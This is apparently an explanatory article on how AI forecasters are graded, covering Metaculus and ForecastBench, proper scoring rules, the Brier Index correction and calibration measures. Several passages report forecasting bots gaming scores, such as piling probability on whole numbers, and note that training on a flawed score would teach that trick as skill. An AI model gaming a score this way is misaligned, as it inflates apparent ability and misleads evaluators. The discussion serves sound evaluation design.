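# Grading probabilistic and hedged forecasts from AI systems

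## What it means to grade a forecast

A forecast is a statement about something not yet known, with a probability that the forecaster either states ("70%") or implies ("probably"). Grading a forecast means comparing it with what happened and turning the comparison into a number or a verdict. Meteorologists have graded their own forecasts since the nineteenth century. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began grading political and economic experts in the 1980s. Tetlock collected predictions that anyone could later check and found that the experts did barely better than chance. Later work found a small group of people who were good at forecasting, whom Tetlock called superforecasters.

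The forecasters being graded are now often AI systems. A language model, usually with a search tool and supporting software, reads the news and returns a probability that a party will win an election or that the price of petrol will pass a certain level. Other AI forecasts appear in ordinary chat answers, expressed in words like "likely" and "may". Either kind is harder to grade than an exam answer, because a grader can't mark a forecast of 70% right or wrong.

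### The parts of a graded forecast

In spring 2026 Metaculus, a website where people and programs post forecasts on public questions, asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. Anthropic is an AI company, and the designation is a US government label for suppliers it regards as a security risk. Along with the headline question, Metaculus gives its own forecasting programs, or bots, some background, the exact criteria for the outcome and the fine print, since a word like "designated" could otherwise mean several things. Another question that season was about the average US petrol price in April. The answer, $4.103 a gallon, came from figures on a particular government website.

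The information cut-off is the date after which nothing may inform the forecast. For questions about the future, a submission deadline mostly enforces the cut-off. Metaculus opened each bot question for only an hour and a half. Its professional human forecasters had three days for the questions they shared with the bots, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half, so neither group had much more recent news than the other.

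The instructions for a yes-or-no question require the bot to end with a probability between 0 and 100%. It must first write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one story that ends in Yes and one that ends in No. Metaculus's own bots generally do this five times per question and combine the answers. If the question asks for a quantity, a bot spreads its probability over a range of values.

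A question's resolution is the decision that its outcome was yes, no or a given value. The Anthropic question resolved Yes. Metaculus annulled 30 of that season's 327 questions instead of resolving them, so the bots' forecasts on those 30 received no grade.

Last, a formula called a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a score. A score means little on its own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow would not be impressive, and concludes that we can only compare forecasters with each other. Metaculus does roughly this. On its main measure, a bot scores zero on a question if its accuracy is average and gains points if it is more accurate than the other forecasters.

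### One forecast, two outcomes

Suppose a bot had put 70% on Yes for the Anthropic question. (The figure is invented, but the question and its resolution are real.) The answer was Yes, so the bot scores fairly well, better than a bot that gave 50% and worse than one that gave 95%. That seems fair, since the 95% forecast put more probability on the correct answer.

If the same question instead resolves No, the bot gets a poor score. The 50% rival scores better, and the 95% rival scores far worse than either. Yet the bot read the same news, reasoned the same way and gave the same 70% forecast in both cases.

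A single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability for Yes. A forecast of 70% for Yes also gives No a 30% chance, and things with a 30% chance happen often, so a No doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A Yes doesn't show that 70% was right either, since it would also fit a forecast of 60% or 85%. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the forecast was wrong. Bot makers seem to understand this, since most winners of Metaculus' bot tournaments cap their predictions at a minimum and a maximum, according to its *FutureEval* (2026).

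A single outcome still provides some evidence, though it is weak. If one bot gave an event a 70% chance and another gave it 35%, and the event happens, a reader who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour the first by two to one, because it gave the event twice the probability. The evidence can be much stronger when the event was supposed to be very improbable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. AI did solve one of these famous mathematics problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. The forecast looks bad mainly because it belongs to a series of misses in the same direction. Alexander complains that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. The outcome alone does not refute the 5%,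 since about one in twenty events given that probability should happen.

So a grader needs many forecasts, and even then the quality of the forecaster becomes clear only slowly. Suppose a bot gives 70% on ten unrelated questions, and 70% is exactly right each time. Exactly seven will resolve Yes only about a quarter of the time, and about one time in twenty, four or fewer will. With a hundred such questions, the count will usually fall between 61 and 79. Much larger collections can show patterns that samples this small would hide. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms that pool many people's forecasts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but in some highly consequential areas they erred in a consistent direction.

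### Where AI forecasts get their grades

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for AI forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so no model could have learned an answer in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the others from regularly updated datasets, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

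In the original design, a set of 1,000 questions went out every two weeks, and AI teams had 24 hours to answer all of them. The dataset questions were about events from a week to ten years ahead. Every night the software checked which events had happened. If a market question was still open, the software measured how far the forecast was from the crowd's latest forecast, as a temporary score until the outcome was known.

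Harford explains that on ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who was always certain and always correct would score 100, and one who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, which is closer to 50 than to 100. A person would get the same score by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all then happened. Ordinary people average 62.8.

Metaculus's main contest for AI is a bot tournament held every four months with $50,000 in prizes, in which a team of professional forecasters answers a sample of the same questions. The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular contest for people, and bots can enter it but can't win its prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Bots held five of the top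 ten places a few weeks before the contest ended, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, still regarded results of this kind as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

A prediction market grades forecasts by profit and loss. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a current estimate of the event's probability. A forecaster whose probabilities are better than the market's can expect to make a profit. An AI system can trade in the market, or a researcher can compare its probability with the price. Harford reports that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on interest-rate decisions.

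Forecasts in ordinary chat answers mostly go ungraded. Asked whether mortgage rates will come down next year, a chatbot might answer that they "may well ease". The answer has no figure and no criteria for deciding whether it came true, and usually nobody goes back to check it. Lack of forecasting ability is not the main reason, since Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

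The best AI systems now forecast standard public questions about as well as the best people. In the newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026), ten Metaculus professionals were ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion, but *Not So Fast*, from the superforecasters' own company, Good Judgment, disputes it.

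### Ranking, training and holding to account

People grade forecasts for different reasons. Someone choosing between systems wants a ranking, so the absolute level of the scores barely matters, but the systems have to answer the same or nearly the same questions. Karger and colleagues require every model to answer the full set. If a model skips a market question, they fill in the crowd's forecast, so that no model gains an edge just by copying prices from the market's website.

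Organizers of a ranking also need to prevent contestants from gaming the scores. Some Metaculus questions have only whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. A few bot makers had their bots put all the probability on the whole numbers and none in between. Human forecasters, who set their forecasts by clicking on a screen, could not easily do the same. This raised the bots' scores without improving their forecasts, so Metaculus had to convert such questions to another format.

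Developers can also use scores to train a model, by scoring its forecasts and adjusting it so that the kinds of answer that scored well become more frequent. This requires many scored forecasts, and soon, so a question about 2035 is no help. ForecastBench is trustworthy because nobody has the answers to its questions yet, but that also makes them unsuitable for this purpose. Developers therefore have good reason to use old questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues describe the problem with those: a model may already know the answers, because the stated end date of its knowledge may be inaccurate and later rounds of training can add newer facts. A flawed score probably also does more harm in training. The whole-number trick might put a few bots in the wrong place on a leaderboard, but a model trained on that score would learn to use the trick as though it were skill.

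Holding a system or its maker accountable usually means judging a single forecast. Suppose a company drops Anthropic as a supplier because the bot gave the designation a 70% chance, and the designation never comes. The company will want to know whether 70% was a reasonable forecast that day and, if it wasn't, who is responsible. Average scores can't answer those questions, even if the bot ranks fourth out of 173 and events it rates at 70% happen seven times in ten.

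A record of forecasts and the reasons for them, made at the time, would at least help. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes close. It presents forecasts and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, and it tracks which questions have since resolved. The reasoning also warrants some suspicion because, as Harford remarks, experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification. A record of outcomes provides a check on such justifications.

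Even in simple cases, a forecaster can serve one of these purposes but not another. A bot that copied the market price on every question might rank respectably with hardly any training, but a company that had to defend its decision would learn nothing from the bot that it couldn't have learned from the market itself.

### Which formula, and whose knowledge

Grading a forecast requires choosing a formula. In the two stories about the 70% forecast, 95% did better than 70% when the answer was Yes and worse when it was No. Any sensible formula gives that order, but formulas differ in the size of the gap. The penalty for the bot that gave 95% and got a No can be mild or severe. Some formulas even give forecasters a better expected score for reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability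 they believe.

The grader also has to decide whose knowledge to judge the forecast against. The forecast of 5% for a Millennium Problem was bad if graded by what happened (the outcome standard), but it may have been good if graded against the probability that the evidence available at the time supported (the evidence standard). The second grade depends heavily on which evidence counts. The forecasters had read some of it, a more patient outsider could have found other evidence, and a few people inside the AI laboratories may have known more than either.

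## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Weather forecasters had trouble with scoring formulas long before anyone scored an AI system. A forecaster graded by a formula can study the formula instead of the weather and report whatever number should score best. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "playing the system" and observed that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a formula that would make this strategy pointless, as a proper scoring rule does.

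Gneiting and Raftery define proper scoring rules by comparing expected scores in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; usually cited in its 2007 journal version). Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. The expected score of any report is the average of its score if it rains and its score if it doesn't, weighted 70 to 30. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The stricter condition matters because a rule that gave every report the same score would also be proper.

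Properness concerns only the incentive to be honest. A badly informed forecaster who sincerely reports 70% for events that happen 20% of the time will still score poorly.

### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

On a yes-or-no question the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Let q be the true probability of Yes and p the reported one. Yes happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)². No happens with probability 1 − q and costs p². The expected score is therefore

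q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term contains the report, p. That term is a square and can't be negative, so the expected score is best (lowest) only when p = q. The same argument holds if q is the forecaster's own belief, so reporting that belief gives the forecaster the best expected score.

The remainder, q(1 − q), is due to luck, and no forecaster can remove it. Even a perfect forecaster will average 0.25 on coin tosses, 0.21 on events with a 70% chance and about 0.01 on events with a 99% chance.

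Brier's own data illustrate the identity. Brier added the squares for rain and for no rain, which doubles the modern score, so the scores here are half of those in the paper. In a sample of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecaster scored 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7 and comes entirely from chance rather than error in the forecast. Forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the square of the gap between 20% and 30%.

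This rule rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes small errors only slightly. Someone who reports 75% when the true probability is 70% does worse by an average of 0.0025 per question, while the honest forecaster's score on each question is either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the outcome. A grader would need about 1,300 independent questions for the honest forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard deviation, so the difference is hard to detect in a small test.

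### Other strictly proper scores

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, also has this property. The forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened: ln p after a Yes, ln(1 − p) after a No. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the best possible score is zero.

If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to (q − p) divided by p(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score peaks at p = q, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

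Doing the same with the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, gives a slope of 2(q − p). In both cases the slope is q − p times a positive multiplier. Any positive multiplier would put the peak in the same place, which is why there are infinitely many strictly proper rules. The multiplier is a weight that determines how quickly the expected score rises as a mistaken report p moves towards q in each part of the scale. This weight is constant for the Brier score, but for the logarithmic score it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

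The beta family is a set of scoring rules with adjustable weights of the form p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), scaled to a fixed total. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them as training rewards for a language model. Beta(2,8), with a = 2 and b = 8, puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%. When a and b are both 1, every probability has equal weight, and the rule is the Brier score apart from a constant factor. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on earlier work by Schervish, connect the weights to decisions. Someone who will cancel an outdoor wedding if the chance of rain exceeds 30% cares whether the forecast is on the correct side of 30%, and hardly cares whether it is 80% or 95%. The weight at 30% determines how much decisions with that threshold count in the score.

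Beta(8,8) also shows that a strictly proper rule can give little incentive for honesty near the ends of the scale. The penalty for a wrong forecast is 0.49997 at 90% and 0.50000 at 99%. An honest forecast still has the best expected score, but the difference is so small that a forecaster could ignore it.

The spherical score represents a forecast as an arrow that extends p along one axis and 1 − p along the other. A forecast of 99% makes a longer arrow than a forecast of 50%, so the rule rescales every arrow to length one by dividing by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The score is the rescaled arrow's length along the axis for the outcome that occurred. On average, the score is higher the closer the arrow's direction is to that of an arrow drawn from the true probabilities, q and 1 − q, and the directions match exactly only when p = q.

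A result that L. J. Savage published in 1971, and that Gneiting and Raftery prove more rigorously, covers all of these rules. It concerns the curve of an honest forecaster's expected score plotted against the forecaster's belief. For a proper rule with higher scores better, this curve sags like a hanging rope, since the outcome is usually most uncertain when the belief is near 50%. If someone believes 70% but reports 90%, their expected score is the height, at 70%, of the straight line that touches the curve at 90%. That line never rises above the curve, so the dishonest report can't do better than the honest one, and it must do worse if the curve has no straight stretches. Any sagging curve yields a proper rule in this way, and every proper rule comes from one, apart from some technical exceptions.

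### What a confident mistake costs

The table gives the three main scores for a forecast of Yes at three levels of confidence. The forecast is "right" if the answer was Yes. Lower is better for the Brier score, and higher is better for the other two.

| Forecast | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Log, right | Log, wrong | Spherical, right | Spherical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
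| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A forecaster who raises a probability from 90% to 99% gains almost nothing under any of the three scoring rules if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the Brier penalty increases by 0.17, on a scale where the worst score is 1. The logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, and would reach 6.9 at 99.9%.

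These differences can affect a choice even though all three rules reward honest reporting. Suppose a form offers only 90% and 99%, and the forecaster believes 95%. Under the Brier score, 99% has the better expected score because it is closer to 95%. Under the logarithmic score, 90% is better unless the forecaster's belief is above about 96%. Properness guarantees only that the honest probability gets the best expected score, so proper rules can disagree about which is better when the form doesn't offer it.

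### Is the logarithmic penalty too harsh?

A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise the average. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that this makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call something impossible when it is only extremely improbable. Selten also thought the rule too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Forecasters seldom have a good theoretical reason to say one in 100,000 rather than one in ten billion, yet that choice could decide which of two forecasters scores higher.

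McCutcheon (2019), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, accepts this description but denies that it is a fault. Someone who truly believed an event had zero probability would bet against it at any odds and could lose without limit, so such a forecast deserves an unlimited penalty. Penalties for probabilities above zero are milder than they sound. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it one chance in a trillion, the penalty is about 40 bits (the same score with logarithms to base 2), equal to the total penalty for forecasting forty coin tosses at 50% each. McCutcheon also imagines scoring a coin toss with a third outcome, "other", for coins that land on their edge or fly off into space. If "other" has a true chance of one in 100,000, a forecaster who gives it a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ scores only about 0.001 worse per toss on average, because that outcome is so rare.

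That reply works for averages over a very long run, but a tournament has a few hundred questions, so one freak result or wrongly recorded outcome can ruin a good forecaster's average. Many graders therefore limit how bad a single score can be. Turtel and colleagues move every probability into the range from 0.1% to 99.9% before scoring, which makes the worst logarithmic score about −6.9. However, the rule then no longer distinguishes 99.9% from 99.9999%, so in that region it is proper but not strictly proper.

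The logarithmic score's severity is useful for rare disasters. Suppose that a thousand events each have a true chance of one in 1,000, and exactly one of them happens. One forecaster said one in 1,000 every time and another said one in 100,000. Their total Brier scores are 0.999 and 1.000, a difference too small to reveal the second forecaster's hundredfold error. Their total logarithmic scores are further apart, at −7.9 and −11.5. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, says that whether sensitivity at small probabilities is good depends on what the grader wants to reward.

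The case for the logarithmic score is stronger on questions with three or more possible answers. Suppose that candidate A wins a three-way election. One bot had given A 50%, B 50% and C nothing. Another had given A 48%, and B and C 26% each. The first gave the winner more probability, yet it gets the worse Brier score in the original all-outcomes form, 0.50 against 0.41, because it had put its remaining probability in one place instead of spreading it. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that with three or more outcomes the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. (McCutcheon removed a technical assumption from their proof.)

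McCutcheon argues that the other rules grade forecasters on predictions nobody has tested. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but they disagree about the die. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die, but the Brier score still ranks Beatrice above Amy because of their forecasts for the die. That ranking seems hard to defend as a judgement of accuracy.

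The same problem arises in practice when a grader chooses whether to score questions separately or together. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 1/2 chance in both New York and Tokyo, another gives it 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. If the grader scores each city separately and adds the Brier scores, the second forecaster wins, 0.48 to 0.50 (lower is better). If the grader treats the two cities as one question with four possible answers and sums the squared errors over all four, the first wins, 0.75 to 0.84. With logarithmic scoring, the score for the combined question equals the sum of the separate scores, so the second forecaster wins either way.

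The considerations above don't help a grader choose a rule for yes-or-no questions, which make up much of AI forecasting. With only two outcomes, the probability given to one fixes the probability given to the other, so every rule depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports Savage's finding that on such questions only the quadratic rule, the Brier score in another form, gives the same average penalty for reporting q when the truth is p as for reporting p when the truth is q. Selten thought fairness required this symmetry. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 99% when the truth is 90% worsens the average score by about 0.14, while reporting 90% when the truth is 99% worsens it by about 0.07. A grader who considers overconfidence the worse error therefore has a reason to prefer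 the logarithmic score.

The choice of scoring rule often makes little difference to rankings. Bickel rescored exams taken by 1,030 Stanford students over five years, in which they assigned probabilities to four possible answers to each question. The correlation between the students' rankings under the quadratic and logarithmic rules fell as low as 0.91 on single questions, but was 0.99 over a whole 15-question exam.

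### Accuracy and absolute error

Simpler measures lack this protection. Accuracy counts a forecast as correct if the outcome it rated most likely happens. A forecaster who believes 70% gets the same expected accuracy, 70%, from reporting 51%, 70% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, though people often call it improper, because an honest report gets the highest expected score but other reports can tie with it. A forecaster under even slight pressure to sound certain can therefore report 100% without lowering their expected accuracy, and nobody could detect the exaggeration from the score.

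Absolute error, the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, is worse than squared error because it rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). This is linear in p, so the best report is 100% when q is above one half and 0% when q is below one half. For a true probability of 70%, the honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened has the same defect, since that score is one minus the absolute error.

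Gneiting and Raftery show the effect on real forecasts. They used 16,015 records of air pressure from the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000, each with five computer forecasts made 48 hours ahead. The five forecasts were too close together. Their typical spread was 2.13 millibars, but the typical error of their average was 3.30, so a sensible forecaster would widen the spread by a factor of about 1.5 or more. Gneiting and Raftery tried a range of factors on the whole dataset to find which scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41. Under the linear score, which is proportional to the forecast's probability density at the true value, the best factor was 0.05, which cuts an already overconfident spread to a twentieth.

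### The Brier Index and its correction

The same flaw turned up in 2026 on one of the main leaderboards for AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had been ranking systems on ForecastBench by Brier score, and found that readers couldn't interpret the results. Superforecasters then had 0.086 and the best language models had 0.103, and few people could tell whether that gap was large. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed taking the square root and turning the scale around:

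Brier Index = (1 − √mean Brier score) × 100%.

On the index, the superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6% and the models' 0.103 became 67.9%. Kučinskas and colleagues warned that the index is not a percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would score only 51%, despite favoring the correct outcome every time.

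They also wrote that the index was strictly proper, reasoning that it is a monotone transformation of the Brier score, so a better Brier score always gives a better index. Readers objected, and one pointed out in a comment that on a single question the square root cancels the square, leaving 100 × (1 − absolute error). Kučinskas and colleagues had themselves explained in a footnote that absolute error is not proper. On March 5, 2026, they added a correction withdrawing the claim and thanking two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, for finding the mistake.

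The mistake is easy to make because a monotone transformation never changes which of two finished scores is better. But forecasters have to choose a report before they know the outcome, and the transformation can change which report has the better expected score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. An honest report will get a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.49, with an average of 0.21. A report of 100% will get 0 or 1, with a worse average of 0.30. Taking the square root of each score raises the honest report's average to 0.42 but leaves the exaggerated report's average at 0.30. On the index, the honest report now has an expected score of 58, and the exaggerated one has 70. Only transformations that multiply every score by the same positive number and add a constant are sure to preserve the order of expected scores.

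The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. Kučinskas and colleagues plotted the best report for ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, and found it very close to the true probability. It is about 72%, and with a hundred questions it would be about 70.2%. The average Brier score over many independent questions varies little by chance, and the square-root curve is almost straight across such a narrow range. ForecastBench gives every model hundreds of questions from different fields, so the incentive to misreport there is negligible. The order of the leaderboard did not change either, because the institute takes the square root only after averaging. Taking the square root for each question before averaging would have ranked systems by absolute error.

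The main risk is that the questions aren't independent. If ten questions all depend on who wins one election, they behave like one question, and the index again favours forecasts of 0% or 100%. A small test on related topics should therefore use the plain Brier score for anything that matters and keep the index for display. With that precaution, the index seems a reasonable compromise. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* also says that an almost proper rule can be worth using if forecasters find it more intuitive.

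The change of scale also shifted the institute's forecast of when models would match superforecasters. Extending a straight line through past results gave March 2027 by Brier score and May 2027 by Brier Index, even though the models were the same. Both dates now look late, since the institute has already reported likely parity.

A forecaster's aims can distort the incentives of a proper score, just as the square root does. The proofs assume that the forecaster wants the best average score. Bickel cites a calculation by Murphy and Winkler for a cautious forecaster, who dislikes a bad score more than they like a good one. Under the quadratic rule, this forecaster's best report for a 90% belief was about 64%. A prize for first place has the opposite effect and encourages overconfident forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes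 a forecaster in 2023 answering a set of questions about US politics in 2025, with the presidential election an even bet. The best way to finish first is to pick a winner and answer every question as though that candidate had won. This strategy has an even chance of scoring very badly or beating every honest entrant.

### Scores for quantities and dates

Many questions ask for a number, such as April's average US petrol price, which came out at $4.103 a gallon. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. It treats the forecast as an endless series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold, and adds up their Brier scores:

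the integral, over all values y, of (F(y) − 1 if the outcome was y or less, F(y) − 0 if not)²,

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to a value of y or less. At each threshold honesty is the best policy, so it is the best policy for the total. The rule is strictly proper for all forecasts with a finite average.

Suppose a bot had spread its probability evenly between $4.00 and $4.20, giving a 25% chance that the price would be $4.05 or less. The price was higher, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.0625. Adding up the scores across all thresholds gives $0.017, or 1.7 cents (lower is better here). A cautious bot that spread its probability evenly from $3.60 to $4.60 would score 8.3 cents. A bot whose range was as narrow as the first but in the wrong place, from $3.80 to $4.00, would score 17 cents. If a forecaster names one price and no spread, the score is the distance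 from the true price, so a grader can compare single guesses with full distributions.

The logarithmic score also works for quantities, using the probability density at the true value, but it gives no credit for being close. The bot that stopped at $4.00 would get minus infinity, and so would a bot that expected $10. Forecasters can also raise their logarithmic scores by putting artificial spikes of density on the values that can actually occur. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened at a 2005 forecasting challenge in Southampton, and Metaculus's bot makers later rediscovered it when they piled probability onto whole numbers. Scores based on F(y) remove the advantage, because a very thin spike adds no more to F than the probability it contains.

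Sometimes a forecaster gives only a range, such as an 80% interval for the date of a product launch. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each day outside adds ten days to the score.

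Suppose one bot gives May 1 to June 10, a width of 40 days, and another gives April 1 to July 10, a width of 100 days. If the launch comes on June 15, the first bot's interval misses by 5 days, so it scores 40 plus ten times 5, or 90, which still beats the second bot's 100. If the launch comes on June 20, the first bot scores 140 and loses.

The factor of ten makes the rule proper. Moving the end of the interval one day later always adds one day to the penalty, but it also subtracts ten days if the launch falls beyond that point. The extra day therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a later launch is above 10%. An honest forecaster stops with a 10% chance left beyond each end, which gives an 80% interval.

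Gneiting and Raftery tested the interval score on a simulated series whose uncertainty kept changing, using 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for making 95% intervals. Each method's intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time. Their average widths were 4.00, 5.45 and 3.79, so a grader who looked only at coverage and width would have picked the third method. But its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for the method that used the true probabilities. The third method's intervals were narrowest on average because it shrank them to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

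## Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart

The three methods in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation scored differently even though they were alike in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Forecasters of yes-or-no events can also be equally well calibrated but differ greatly in quality.

### Measuring calibration

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) formally defines perfect calibration as P(y = 1 | p = q) = q for every q, where p is the forecast and y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability.

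Suppose a bot answers ten questions. It gives 90% to five of them, and four of those five resolve Yes. It gives 10% to the other five, and one of those resolves Yes.

A reliability diagram plots such a record, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of questions that resolved Yes on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. The bot's 90% forecasts resolved Yes 80% of the time, so that point is below the diagonal. Its 10% forecasts resolved Yes 20% of the time, so that point is above it. The bot is overconfident because its forecasts are too close to 0% and 100%. If its probabilities were all too high, both points would lie below the diagonal.

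Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Most forecasters use many different probabilities, so the grader first sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and then calculates

ECE = the sum over all bins of (n/N) × |share of Yes in the bin − average forecast in the bin|,

where n is the number of forecasts in the bin and N is the total number. Both of the bot's gaps are ten percentage points, so its ECE is 0.10.

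The choice of bins can greatly change the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose ten forecasts average 50% and half the questions resolve Yes. If one bin holds all ten, the ECE is zero, because the errors on the low and high forecasts cancel. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it. With only one question in each bin, the ECE becomes the average absolute error, which rewards exaggerated confidence.

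Chance also inflates ECE when bins are small. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads its forecasts evenly over ten bins. With 100 questions, its ECE will still average about 0.10, because the share of events that occur in a bin of ten seldom matches the forecast probability exactly. With 1,000 questions, the average falls to about 0.03. An ECE of 0.05 therefore means little unless the grader also reports the number of questions and the bins.

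### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Each point on the curve corresponds to a probability threshold. The vertical axis shows the share of questions resolved Yes that had forecasts above the threshold, and the horizontal axis shows the same share for questions resolved No.

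For the bot, any threshold between 10% and 90% correctly flags four of the five Yes questions and raises one false alarm among the five No questions. The curve therefore runs from the bottom left corner to the point (0.2, 0.8) and then to the top right corner, and the area under it is 0.80. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen Yes question had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen No question, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.50 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

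Only the order of the forecasts affects the AUC. If the bot divided all its probabilities by ten, its forecasts would be far too low, but its AUC would still be 0.80.

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score is sensitive to both qualities, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate the terms, the grader groups the questions by forecast. Let P be the forecast in a group, f the share of that group that resolved Yes, and b the share of all questions that resolved Yes. Calibration error is the average of (f − P)² and discrimination is the average of (f − b)², with each group weighted by its size. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions. (Most papers call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Resolution" in that sense has nothing to do with how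 a question resolves.)

In the bot's two groups, f is 0.8 and 0.2, and b is 0.5. The calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01, the discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09 and the uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score should be 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Scoring the forecasts directly gives the same result. The eight forecasts on the correct side scored 0.01 each and the two on the wrong side scored 0.81 each, for a total of 1.70 over ten questions, or an average of 0.17.

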